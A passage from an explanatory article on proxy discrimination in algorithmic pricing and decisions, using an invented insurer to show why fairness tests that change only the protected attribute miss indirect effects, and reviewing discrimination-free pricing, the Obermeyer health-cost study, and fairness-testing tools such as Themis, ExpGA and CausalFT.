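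In a regression, their approach includes the protected attribute when estimating the coefficients, then gives everyone the same average value for it when making predictions. The postcode coefficient therefore stays at 20 and does not absorb the other 60. Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from a US system that identifies unemployed people who may need help finding work. They reported that it could eliminate proxy effects while predicting better than a model without the disputed variables. The later work added a justification from probability theory and ways to correct the total premium.

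*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* applies the same idea to its invented defendants. When the model uses race, the average predicted chance of missing court is 20% for white defendants and 80% for Black defendants. With race averaged out, the figures are 37% and 64%. The remaining 27-point gap comes entirely from the difference in criminal records.

### Getting the protected data

The insurer cannot estimate μ(*x*, *d*) without knowing *d* for the customers in its training data. Once it has set its prices, it can quote a new customer a price without asking about their group. Even so, collecting the training data can be difficult, because customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive, and some may answer untruthfully. Lindholm and colleagues add that collecting it could lead to legal challenges. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to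 collect and disclose such data, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

Some methods work with incomplete or noisy data on protected attributes. Lindholm and colleagues have developed a neural network for insurers that know the protected attributes of only some of their customers. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, have a trusted third party estimate the discrimination-free prices and send them to the insurer. The third party receives claims and covariates, which the insurer can transform first. It holds the protected attributes with random errors deliberately added, so that no single record reliably reveals a person's group.

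The third party needs to correct for these errors. Suppose its records show the wrong group for one in five of the invented insurer's customers, chosen at random. In the South, the people recorded as A would then be eight members of A and eight of B, with average claims of 170 instead of 120. If the third party ignored the errors, it would set prices of about 128 and 192. The difference of 64 is much closer to the unaware insurer's 80 than to the correct 20. But if it knows the error rate, it can calculate how many people in each category are misrecorded and use that to recover the true averages.

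Zhang and colleagues provide methods with mathematical guarantees for both known and unknown error rates. They mention that errors can also arise when a company infers protected attributes from other data. Errors in race estimated from surnames and addresses would be harder to correct than random errors, because they vary with postcode.

### When a covariate really does predict the outcome

The gap of 12 that remains in the running example is unrelated to proxies, as was the earlier gap between an insurer's older male customers and its younger female ones.

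In a case like this, a price list without any proxy effect can fail several standard tests of fairness between groups. Lindholm and colleagues constructed an example with two covariates, one of which determines a customer's average claims while the other affects only how widely the claims vary. Both correlate with the protected attribute, but the attribute adds no information about claims once the covariates are known. Charging average claims then involves no proxy discrimination, yet it breaks all three of the most popular group fairness rules:

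- Prices should be unrelated to the protected attribute.
- Among people with the same claims, prices should be unrelated to the attribute.
- Among people who pay the same price, claims should be unrelated to the attribute.

The third failure is less serious than it sounds. People who pay the same price have the same average claims regardless of group, and only the spread of their claims differs between groups.

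Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends partly on why the groups differ. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* points out that Black Americans may have longer criminal records partly because of discriminatory policing. The risk scores it reviews leave out race, and some also leave out education or employment because these correlate with race, but all use criminal history or some other record of past crime. Averaging out race would correct the weight a model gives to a criminal record, but it would not remove unfair arrests from that record.

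### When the target is skewed

A model can also produce unequal outcomes because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. In the best-known case, US health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

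In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically selected for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

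This happened because Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020) wrote in a commentary on the study that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

Comparing average scores would not have revealed this. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, which might suggest that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only when they compared the scores with separate measures of health.

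Researchers often call cost a "proxy" for health in this study, but here the proxy is the target the algorithm predicts, not a covariate that stands in for race. Even a perfect prediction of cost would underestimate the needs of people who struggle to get treatment. The discrimination-free formula would not fully solve this. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, and people who could not get to a doctor have fewer claims, so averaging out race would leave their low scores largely in place.

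Changing the target helped much more. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

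### Forcing equal outcomes without seeing the groups

Someone who objects to any gap between groups, whatever its cause, could require equal average outcomes. The hypothetical insurer could comply by charging everyone 160. Each member of A in the North would then pay 60 more than their expected claims, and each member of B in the South would pay 60 less.

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study this kind of trade-off in general. They ask how similar the mix of groups can be across price levels while everyone still pays exactly what their risk implies. If the mixes must differ by less than a certain amount, exact pricing becomes impossible, and they calculate how far prices must then depart from risk. In the running example, exact pricing requires four prices, and each one reveals the customer's group.

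Another approach is to train a model to produce equal outcomes across groups without giving it the protected attribute as an input. The training procedure can use the attribute to check whether the groups' outcomes match, but the finished model does not receive it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this approach can make the model rely even more on proxies, although it seems to satisfy both a ban on using the attribute and a demand for equal results.

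Researchers simulated an employer that had hired people purely on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. When the researchers trained a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, it did so by favouring long hair, the only feature besides experience that it could use to tell men and women apart. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

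The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained two models on the altered data, one ordinary and one with a constraint to narrow the gap. The constraint changed 43 decisions from admit to reject, including those for five women whose other features resembled the men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that the constrained model favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. It could therefore reject a woman applying to study machine learning whom the ordinary model would have admitted.

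Five applicants is a small number, the bias was artificial, and the features revealed gender only weakly (AUC 0.59), but the mechanism doesn't depend on these details. Without access to the protected attribute, a model can favour a group only by favouring people whose covariates resemble that group's. If the covariates reveal the attribute completely, the model can reproduce any rule that uses the attribute directly.

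Lipton and colleagues found that using the attribute openly, by setting a different cut-off for each group, was more efficient. In the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The constrained model could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. They also preserved the ranking of applicants within each group. However, separate cut-offs treat people differently because of their sex, which the group-blind approach was meant to avoid, and their legal status is disputed.

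A group-blind parity rule also gives companies a reason to collect more proxies. A feature that reveals group membership makes the target easier to meet, even if it predicts nothing else. If a regulator ordered the invented insurer to equalise average prices between ethnic groups without using ethnicity, the insurer could add customers' first language to its model and give discounts to speakers of some languages, even if language had nothing to do with their claims.

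## Why changing only the protected feature misses the effect

After the invented insurer deletes group membership, a test that changes only group membership shows no price difference for any customer. Members of B still pay 48 more than members of A on average, and 36 of that is proxy discrimination. Writing the test as an equation helps show why it misses this gap.

Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the model's output for a person with covariates *x* and protected attribute *a*. The model passes if

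*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a′*) for all *x* and every pair of values *a* and *a′*.

The group gap also depends on something missing from this equation, which is how common each set of covariates is within each group. Let P(*x* | B) be the share of group B with covariates *x*, and likewise for A. The gap then splits into two parts:

gap = the sum over all *x* of [*f*(*x*, B) − *f*(*x*, A)] × P(*x* | B)
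plus the sum over all *x* of *f*(*x*, A) × [P(*x* | B) − P(*x* | A)].

The first part is the average result of the isolated test for members of B. The second is the gap that would remain if the model treated everybody as a member of A. This gap exists only because the two groups have different covariates, and the isolated test gives no information about it. Economists have long used the same split to study wage gaps.

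The table applies this to four ways of setting the insurer's prices. The last column shows how much of each gap is proxy discrimination.

| Price | Isolated test | Part due to covariates | Group gap | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group and postcode | 100 | 12 | 112 | 0 |
| Uses postcode only | 0 | 48 | 48 | 36 |
| Average of those two prices | 50 | 30 | 80 | 18 |
| Discrimination-free price | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

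The postcode-only price and the discrimination-free price both score zero on the test that changes only the protected feature, although only the postcode-only price contains proxy discrimination. The price with the worst score on this test also contains no proxy discrimination.

### How software searches for violations

A person can try the test on a few customers by hand, but a model with many inputs has too many possible customers for that. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced a program called Themis that automates the search. The user supplies the software to test and a list of the valid values for each input. To test loan software for racial discrimination, Themis does the following:

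1. It fills in a loan application with random valid values and records the decision.
2. It changes the applicant's race to each of the other possible values, keeps the rest of the application the same and runs the software again.
3. If any of these decisions differs from the original, it counts the application as discriminatory.
4. It repeats this with new applications until it has a precise enough estimate of the share that are discriminatory.

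If that share is *p* after *r* applications, the margin of error is *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *r*), where *z* is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. When 11% of applications are discriminatory, about 260 applications are enough for a margin of five percentage points. If the decision never changes, *p* is zero and so is the calculated margin, so Themis stops after its minimum number of applications. It would report a score of exactly zero for the insurer that uses only postcode.

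Testing random applications is an inefficient way to find violations when few exist. According to a 2022 survey also called *Fairness Testing*, a later tool, Aequitas, first looks for violations at random, then varies the other features of each one it finds. The idea is that models usually treat similar inputs similarly, so violations should cluster.

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduces ExpGA, which chooses its starting points more carefully. It uses an explanation tool to find records in which the protected feature had a large influence on the output. It then swaps and alters the other features of these records over many rounds, favouring records whose output is most sensitive to the protected feature. In one hour of testing a neural network for gender discrimination on the Adult data, ExpGA tried 491,323 records and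 found that 141,049 (29%) were discriminatory. Aequitas found 1,797 among 85,629 (2%). Both tools tested the same network, so these percentages measure how well each tool searches, not how many real people the network treats differently.

### Recent papers that use the test

Tests that change only the protected feature are still common. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* calls this a "prevalent approach" and lists uses in image recognition, in speech recognition, and in language, where testers often swap names. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adjust some related features in part of *Fairness Invariants*, but still use Themis and ExpGA to find violations in neural networks.

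*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (Dong and Quan, 2026), a paper aimed at insurers and other regulated firms, proposes a neural network with a training penalty meant to make it fair. To test the network, Dong and Quan copy each record, change the sensitive feature in the copy and compare the outputs. They recognise that other features can act as proxies when an insurer removes a sensitive one.

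One of Dong and Quan's experiments uses artificial data with three yes-or-no features. The sensitive feature *X*₁ matches *X*₂ 70% of the time. The outcome has an 80% chance of being positive if *X*₂ and *X*₃ are both 1, and a 20% chance otherwise. They describe the indirect link between *X*₁ and the outcome as indirect discrimination. With the penalty, their model scores 0.0000 on all four fairness measures, and they conclude that the penalty effectively removes bias.

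Those measures all depend on changing *X*₁ alone. A model that predicted the outcome perfectly well from *X*₂ and *X*₃ would also score zero, because it wouldn't use *X*₁. But its average prediction would still be 41% for people with *X*₁ = 1 and 29% for everyone else. This gap of 12 percentage points is the indirect effect that Dong and Quan built into the data, and a score of zero doesn't show that their model removed it. The gap isn't proxy discrimination as defined here, because *X*₁ adds no information about the outcome once *X*₂ and *X*₃ are known.

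### When the attribute is not an input

If a model doesn't use the protected attribute, its output depends only on *x*, so we can write *f*(*x*, *a*) = *g*(*x*). The test then compares *g*(*x*) with itself, and the result is zero for any *g*. If the invented insurer tripled its price in the South from 200 to 600, the result would still be zero, while the group gap would grow from 48 to 288.

If a network ignores the protected feature, even a more powerful search that changes only that feature cannot reveal discrimination through proxies. The tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* joins two copies of a network, gives them the same covariates but different protected values, and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. Here the outputs would always be the same. ExpGA would have no records to start from, because it looks for records in which the protected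 feature strongly influenced the output.

Akash and colleagues give an example using a short hiring program that other researchers had written. The program considers only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank number is better. It hires anyone whose college is ranked 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. In the artificial population of applicants, being above a certain value on an ethnicity scale adds 5 to a person's college rank. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college rank of 17 scores −4 and is hired. With a college rank of 22, the same applicant would score −9 and be rejected.

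Changing ethnicity alone never changes a decision, because the program doesn't use ethnicity. When Akash and colleagues also adjusted college rank to match the new ethnicity, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants. They also ran AFT, an existing fairness-testing tool, on the same program. It found none of these cases, although they ran only one round of its search, which is usually repeated.

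Fan and colleagues define a violation so that features closely related to the attribute can change with it. But ExpGA finds these features using a graph of word meanings, which links "actor" to gender and would be unlikely to link a postcode to ethnicity.

### When the attribute shares its influence with proxies

A model can use the protected attribute and its proxies at the same time. Suppose the invented insurer builds one model with group membership and one without, then charges the average of the two prices. Firms often average models to make their predictions more stable.

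| Group | Postcode | Price with group | Price without group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| A | South | 120 | 200 | 160 |
| B | North | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| B | South | 220 | 200 | 210 |

Relabelling any customer from A to B raises the price by 50. But members of A pay 120 on average and members of B pay 200, a gap of 80. The remaining 30 arises because living in the South now adds 50 to the price, and members of B are 60 percentage points more likely to live there. Only 20 of that 50 is due to living in the South itself, so 12 of the 30 is a real postcode effect and the other 18 is proxy discrimination.

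Common training methods can produce a similar split without anyone combining two models. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise. When two inputs are correlated, it tends to move some of the larger coefficient's weight to the smaller one. With a moderate penalty (0.4 on inputs scaled to equal variance), the invented insurer's coefficient for group membership would fall from 100 to 68, and its postcode coefficient would rise from 20 to 28. The isolated test would give 68, while the gap would be about 85.

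Improving the test result can make proxy discrimination worse. If the insurer gives a weight *w* to the price that uses group membership and 1 − *w* to the price that doesn't, the isolated test gives 100*w* and proxy discrimination contributes 36 × (1 − *w*) to the gap, so lowering the first number raises the second. The most accurate model that passes the test completely is the unaware one, which has the full proxy effect, so a developer who trains a model to be as accurate as possible while passing the test is training it to use proxies. This problem could not appear in Dong and Quan's artificial data, because *X*₁ has no effect of its own there for the other features to absorb.

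### When the altered person hardly exists

The equation requires equal outputs for all *x*, including combinations of features that few or no real people have. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* mentions a dataset with 19 features and about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Training affects a model's outputs mainly for records like those in its training data. For other records, the outputs depend on how the model extrapolates.

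Suppose that everyone in group A lived in the North and everyone in group B lived in the South. The insurer's data would then contain only Northern members of A, who cost 100, and Southern members of B, who cost 220. A model could explain the difference of 120 by any combination of a group effect *c* and a postcode effect of 120 − *c*:

| Group effect | Postcode effect | Price for A in the North | Price for B in the South | Isolated test |
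|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 220 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 220 | 100 |
| 300 | −180 | 100 | 220 | 300 |

Each real customer would pay the same price under any of these models, and the models fit the data equally well, but their test results differ. An insurer that wanted to pass the test could choose the first model without changing anyone's bill.

Real data are rarely so extreme, but parts of a dataset can come close. Changing only sex in the Adult data creates thousands of records of women listed as husbands, and a model has almost no real examples of such records to learn from. Akash and colleagues avoid this by also changing "husband" to "wife".

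Researchers who use the isolated test know about this problem. Galhotra and colleagues note that age and education are correlated, so changing one without the other may produce unrealistic people. Dong and Quan say that the policyholder they use for comparison "may not exist in real life". *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that such inputs can cause false positives, where a tester reports discrimination that no real person would experience. The isolated test can also produce false negatives, as the first row of the table shows.

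A tester can reduce the risk by checking whether the data include enough people from the other group with similar covariates. The original insurer has ten members of A in the South and ten members of B in the North, so the comparison is at least based on real customers. However, the data are most likely to fail this check where a covariate is a very strong proxy.

### Importance scores have the same weakness

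Developers often use importance scores to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's output. A low score for the protected feature doesn't show that the model is fair, because the score can miss discrimination through proxies, much as the isolated test can.

A permutation score measures how much a result changes when someone shuffles a feature's values among the people in the data. If the insurer that averages two prices shuffled group membership and recalculated everyone's price, the gap between the real groups would fall from 80 to 30. The score would therefore be 50, the same as in the isolated test. For the insurer that uses postcode alone, the score would be zero.

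Scoring the covariates can be more useful. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, shuffle one feature at a time, retrain the model and measure how much the gap between groups changes. They warn that this may miss a feature's contribution when the feature is correlated with others. Suppose the insurer that uses only postcode adds customers' telephone area codes, which match the postcodes exactly. If it shuffles postcode and retrains, the new model relies on area code instead and the gap stays at 48. The same happens if it shuffles area code, so both features score zero even though the whole gap comes from the information they share.

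The second method trains thousands of small models, each on a random fifth of the features and a fifth of the people. It compares all the models with those that lack a given feature. If two features are duplicates, many of the small models would lack both, so the method can attribute part of the effect to each. On the Adult data, this method identified being a husband as the feature that contributed most to unequal predictions for men and women.

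Shapley values, another popular kind of importance score, divide a prediction among a model's features. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals a person's features one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The two main ways to fill in the features still hidden are to use values from randomly chosen people, which ignores correlations, or to use only people who share the features already revealed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

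A member of B in the South pays the unaware price of 200, which is 40 above the average of 160. A calculation that ignores correlations attributes all 40 to postcode and none to group membership. For the insurer that averages two prices, the same method attributes 25 to group membership for members of B and −25 for members of A, again a difference of 50.

If the calculation accounts for correlations between features, group membership gets some credit even from the unaware model. Learning only that a customer belongs to B raises the expected price from 160 to 184, because most members of B live in the South. If the postcode is already known, learning the group changes nothing. Group membership therefore gets the average of 24 and zero, which is 12, and postcode gets the remaining 28. For members of A, group membership gets −12. The difference of 24 between the groups does signal a problem,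 but it matches neither the gap of 48 nor the proxy part of 36. It also depends on irrelevant details. If the insurer added the duplicate area code, every price would stay the same but the difference would fall to 16, because group membership would be revealed first in only a third of the possible orders.

Mougan Navarro's own method trains a second model to predict people's group from the scores of all the features. Accurate predictions suggest that the first model treats the groups differently. This would flag the unaware insurer, since postcode adds 40 to the price for 80% of group B and only 20% of group A. But it would flag the discrimination-free price equally well. Although postcode adds only 10 there, it does so for the same people, so the second model could still predict the group correctly 80% of the time.

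### When the test overstates the gap

Changing only the protected feature can also give a result larger than the group gap, when a covariate's effect runs in the opposite direction to the attribute's direct effect. Suppose living in the South reduced a customer's expected claims by 50 instead of adding 20, and the insurer used both group and postcode. Relabelling a customer from A to B would still add 100 to the price. But members of B are more likely to live in the South, where prices would now be lower, so they would pay 160 on average and members of A would pay 90. The gap would be 70. The test correctly measures how relabelling affects each customer's price, but 100 would be too high as an estimate of the gap.

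The two numbers can also differ when opposite effects cancel out, as they did at the lender whose two branches favoured different sexes. Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predicted income or credit risk. Twelve were designed to avoid discrimination, including a decision tree trained on the Adult data to avoid gender discrimination. Changing gender altered the tree's prediction for 11.27% of inputs, but the share of positive predictions differed by only 0.52 percentage points between men and women. Themis had generated the other features at random, independently of gender, so they could not have offset a direct effect. The tree must have favoured men in some cases and women in others, and these differences almost cancelled out. Changing race altered its prediction for 38.40% of inputs.

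Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap between groups can never exceed the share of inputs whose output changes when only the protected attribute changes. The proof gives every possible input equal weight, so passing the isolated test rules out a gap only in a population where the protected attribute is unrelated to everything else. In such a population, half of each of the invented insurer's groups would live in the South, both groups would pay an average of 160 under the postcode-only price, and the gap of 48 would disappear. By default, Themis also samples all possible inputs equally, even when it measures the gap between groups, so it would miss the effect there too.

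### What the test is good for

The isolated test shows precisely, but only, whether the model uses the protected attribute directly. Direct use matters because the law treats direct discrimination severely. The test can also confirm that a company has removed an attribute it promised not to use.

The test is also unusually easy to run. The tester needs no theory of how ethnicity affects where people live, no data on real customers' attributes, and no access to the model's internals. The tester also doesn't need to know the correct decision for each applicant, because the test only compares two outputs. Galhotra and colleagues designed their definition with this ease in mind, and contrast it with definitions that require estimating probabilities or knowing the future.

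If a realistic applicant would get a loan as a man but be refused as a woman, the lender needs to explain the difference, whatever the group averages are. A violation that appears only for an unrealistic combination of features is weaker evidence, but it may still reveal a fault in the model.

Passing a test that changes only the protected feature is not evidence that software is free of indirect discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues discuss software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose where in the United States to offer free same-day delivery. It excluded some minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them. They write that Themis could have detected this before the launch. But they also say that the software did not explicitly consider race, so changing race alone would have had no effect. Themis could have found the problem only by comparing groups on data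 about real neighbourhoods. It can do this if the user supplies the data. Galhotra and colleagues call this measuring "apparent discrimination", but they did not evaluate the option in their experiments.

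## Tests that move the related covariates as well

The isolated test misses the invented insurer's proxy discrimination because it leaves postcode unchanged. A dependence-aware perturbation changes the protected attribute and shifts related covariates by amounts estimated from data. It doesn't establish what would have happened to a particular customer if she had belonged to the other group, because that requires a causal model.

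### Direct and indirect sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes. Suppose that a price *h* depends on a protected attribute *D* and a covariate *X*, and that *X* varies with *D*. Leaving out constants,

*h* = *bD* + *cX* and *X* = *rD* + noise.

If *D* rises by one unit and *X* stays fixed, the price changes by *b*. If *X* changes with *D*, it rises by *r* on average, which changes the price by a further *rc*, for a total of *b* + *rc*.

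For the invented insurer, *D* is 1 for members of group B and *X* is 1 for Southerners. Because 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the South, *r* is 0.6.

| Price | Change with postcode fixed (*b*) | Southern surcharge (*c*) | Change with postcode following (*b* + 0.6*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 0 | 80 | 48 |
| Discrimination-free | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Group and postcode | 100 | 20 | 112 |
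| Group and postcode, if the South were cheaper | 100 | −50 | 70 |
| Smaller group surcharge, same Southern discount | 30 | −50 | 0 |

When *b* is zero, the dependence-aware test still finds the whole indirect effect. In the last row, where *b* and *c* have opposite signs, the direct and indirect effects cancel, so the test gives zero even though every member of B pays 30 more than a neighbour in A. A tester who used only the dependence-aware test would miss this direct discrimination.

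Each figure in the last column also equals the group gap. With two groups and a linear price, moving the covariate by the average difference between the groups turns the average member of A into the average member of B. A tester who wants only the gap can compare the two groups' average prices. Dependence-aware tests are more useful for finding which covariates contribute most or which customers are affected. They can also handle an attribute like age, which doesn't divide people into two groups.

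### Marginal fairness and cascade sensitivity

Huang and Pesenti (2025), in *Marginal Fairness*, apply sensitivity analysis to insurance prices. Insurers usually charge more than expected claims because they add a margin for risk. The paper therefore covers a broad class of pricing rules that average a customer's possible claims but can give some outcomes more weight than others. With equal weights, the price is expected claims. A cautious insurer might charge the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

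The insurer first models claims *Y* using both the protected attribute *D* and the permitted covariates *X*. It then sets a price ρ(*Y* | *X*) for each value of *X*, without using the customer's own *D*. The pricing rule is marginally fair if

∂ρ(*Y* | *X*) ÷ ∂*D* = 0,

which means that a very small change in the protected attribute, with *X* held fixed, leaves the price unchanged.

An unaware price does not pass automatically, because the change is made in the model of claims and not in the finished price list. For a numerical attribute, Huang and Pesenti stretch everyone's value by the same small percentage. If claims equal β₀ + β₁*X* + β₂*D* and the insurer charges expected claims, the sensitivity for customers with *X* = *x* is

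β₂ × E[*D* | *X* = *x*],

where E[*D* | *X* = *x*] is the average value of the attribute among those customers.

This basic version leaves the other covariates where they are. Huang and Pesenti acknowledge that it would hold postcode fixed even if nationality and postcode were strongly correlated. Their extension, cascade sensitivity, moves the other covariates in three steps:

1. Find where a person's covariate ranks among people with the same value of the protected attribute. For example, a driver might have more experience than 70% of 50-year-olds.
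2. Change the protected attribute slightly.
3. Give the person the covariate value that has the same rank among people with the new attribute value.

If there are more covariates, the method ranks each one among people who also share the earlier covariates. Statisticians call this construction the inverse Rosenblatt transform. When *X* = *rD* + noise, the cascade sensitivity works out as

(β₂ + *r*β₁) × E[*D* | *X* = *x*].

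This is the earlier *b* + *rc*, multiplied by the average value of the attribute.

Suppose that expected claims rise by 2 with each year of age and fall by 1 with each year of driving experience, and that each extra year of age brings 0.8 years of experience on average. For customers whose average age is 50, raising each age by 1% adds half a year on average. If experience stays fixed, their expected claims rise by 1 on average. If experience changes with age, it rises by 0.4 years on average, and expected claims rise by only 0.6.

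When a pricing rule fails, Huang and Pesenti look for the smallest change to the outcome weights that brings the sensitivity to zero. They apply the method to simulated data and a French motor insurance dataset, and compare the results with the unaware price and the discrimination-free price.

The method needs no causal model, but it assumes that people keep their rank among their peers when the protected feature changes. Analysts can measure how driving experience differs between ages, but they cannot tell from the data whether a driver with more experience than 70% of her peers would still be ahead of 70% at another age. Analysts with some causal knowledge can hold certain covariates fixed. For example, they can keep country of birth fixed when they change religion, because country of birth may influence someone's religion but a change of religion cannot alter where they were born.

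### What a sensitivity of zero means

An unaware price can fail the marginal fairness test even when there is no proxy discrimination. Huang and Pesenti point out that a price can be sensitive to *D* even when *D* and *X* are statistically independent, because claims depend on *D*. In that case *X* contains no information about *D* and cannot be a proxy for it, so the unaware price equals the discrimination-free price.

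The result also depends on which outcomes the insurer bases the price on. In one of the paper's examples, the protected attribute affects only the smaller claims. Suppose 80% of claims are below 1,000 and depend on the attribute, while the other 20% are above 1,000 and do not. A price based on the worst 10% of outcomes is marginally fair, but a price based on the average outcome is not.

A yes-or-no attribute, such as whether someone is female, can't change by a small amount, so Huang and Pesenti slightly change the share of people in each group instead. In their example of mortgage applicants, men tend to earn more than women. If 80% of the applicants are men, a perturbation of 0.2 lowers that share to about 76%, and the distribution of incomes shifts to match. If 20% are men, the same perturbation raises the share to about 24%.

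The shift is always towards an even split, so if the groups are already equal in size, there is no shift and the sensitivity is zero. The invented insurer has 50 customers in each group, so any price it set from postcode would pass, with or without the cascade. The prices of a motor insurer with equal numbers of male and female customers would also pass, although the EU's ban on pricing by sex is one of the paper's main motivations. A different kind of perturbation would avoid this problem, but it would also give different sensitivities in other cases.

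Huang and Pesenti argue that small shifts avoid the impossible people that a full switch can create, but this is only partly true for yes-or-no attributes. The basic formula compares the expected claims of a woman and a man with the same covariates, so for a customer recorded as a wife, it still requires a prediction for a man recorded as a wife.

### A related method that holds permitted covariates fixed

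*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) also requires zero sensitivity to the protected attribute, but it moves only that attribute. It has no equivalent of the cascade, so a customer's postcode would stay the same when that attribute changes.

The method keeps the insurer's pricing rule and changes the probabilities that go into it. It searches for the probabilities closest to the real ones under which the price no longer responds to small changes in the protected attribute. If several attributes are protected, such probabilities may not exist. The method then finds a separate set for each attribute and combines them into a compromise.

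Miao and Pesenti also require expected claims, given the permitted covariates, to stay the same. This is meant to ensure that premiums cover claims and that customers do not subsidise one another. But if an insurer charges exactly the expected claims, its prices cannot change. The invented insurer would therefore have to keep its unaware prices, including the proxy effect. If an insurer adds a margin for risk, only the margin could change.

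### CausalFT

Software testers have also tried to use the links between protected features and covariates. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* introduces CausalFT, an add-on for existing programs that search for discriminatory pairs of records. It works as follows:

1. It learns a causal graph from the training data, showing which features appear to influence which others.
2. Among the covariates that the protected feature influences directly, it chooses the one with the largest estimated effect. In a law school dataset, for example, it matches race with scores on the law school admission test.
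3. It starts the search from pairs of records that can differ in both the protected feature and the chosen covariate, then varies only the remaining features.
4. It checks the pairs it finds. If two records differ in both features, it looks for a real record that differs from one of them in the protected feature alone.

The researchers added CausalFT to six search programs, including ExpGA, and tested four models on eight datasets. They compared the results with and without CausalFT separately for each protected feature and each of three measures, making 1,296 comparisons. CausalFT improved the original program's result in 1,209 of them, or 93%.

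Steps 3 and 4 use different definitions of a violation. During the search, a pair of records counts as a violation if the outputs differ and the records differ in the protected feature, the chosen covariate or both. This would be a poor definition of discrimination, since it could count two white applicants with different test scores. The final count therefore uses the original definition, in which only the protected feature may differ.

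In published tests of a five-layer neural network for sex discrimination on the Adult data, adding CausalFT raised the average number of pairs from about 2,615 to 4,314. Of the 4,314, 649 did not meet the original definition, and CausalFT repaired 476 of them. Excluding all 649, the number of pairs would still have risen by 40%, so the wider definition does not explain most of the increase.

However, one record can belong to several pairs, and the number of distinct records that revealed discrimination rose much less. Averaged over the six programs, these records went from 27.5% to 28.5% of those generated, and two programs did slightly worse. Gains were larger elsewhere. On a Dutch dataset, one program found 3,440 discriminatory records among 10,000 with CausalFT and 3,020 without it.

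The 93% also combines violations with gaps between groups, which make up two of the three measures and account for 864 of the 1,296 comparisons. The researchers calculated these gaps on generated records, and a larger gap there need not mean a larger gap among real people.

A more basic limitation is that CausalFT still counts only isolated violations. Suppose it tested the unaware insurer and began with a member of A in the North and a member of B in the South. Their prices are 120 and 200, so the pair would count as a violation during the search. CausalFT would then look for a partner with the same postcode, and the two prices would be identical. It would therefore report no violations, however strong the proxy effect. The hiring test by Akash and colleagues is closer to a true dependence-aware test because it adjusted college rank along with ethnicity and counted the changed decisions.

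The causal graphs are not always believable. In the one learned from the Adult data, age influences gender through marital status. Graphs learned from repeated resamples of the data differed by only 1.6 links on average, but a method can make the same mistake consistently. Such errors do less harm in CausalFT than in a method that calculates its final result from the graph, because CausalFT uses the graph only to decide where to search. Choosing the covariate from the graph also worked better than choosing it by correlation in 64% of the comparisons.

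### Comparing the gradients of two models

*fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test a model without creating altered versions of people. The tester trains a second, "auxiliary" model to predict the protected attribute from the covariates. For each real person, the test compares how small changes in the covariates affect the two models' outputs.

A model's gradient lists how fast its output changes as each input changes. If the changes that make someone look more like a member of B also raise their price, the gradients of the group and price models point in similar directions, which the test counts as a sign of unfairness. The person passes if the gradients are at right angles, meaning that the changes that raise the price don't affect the group prediction.

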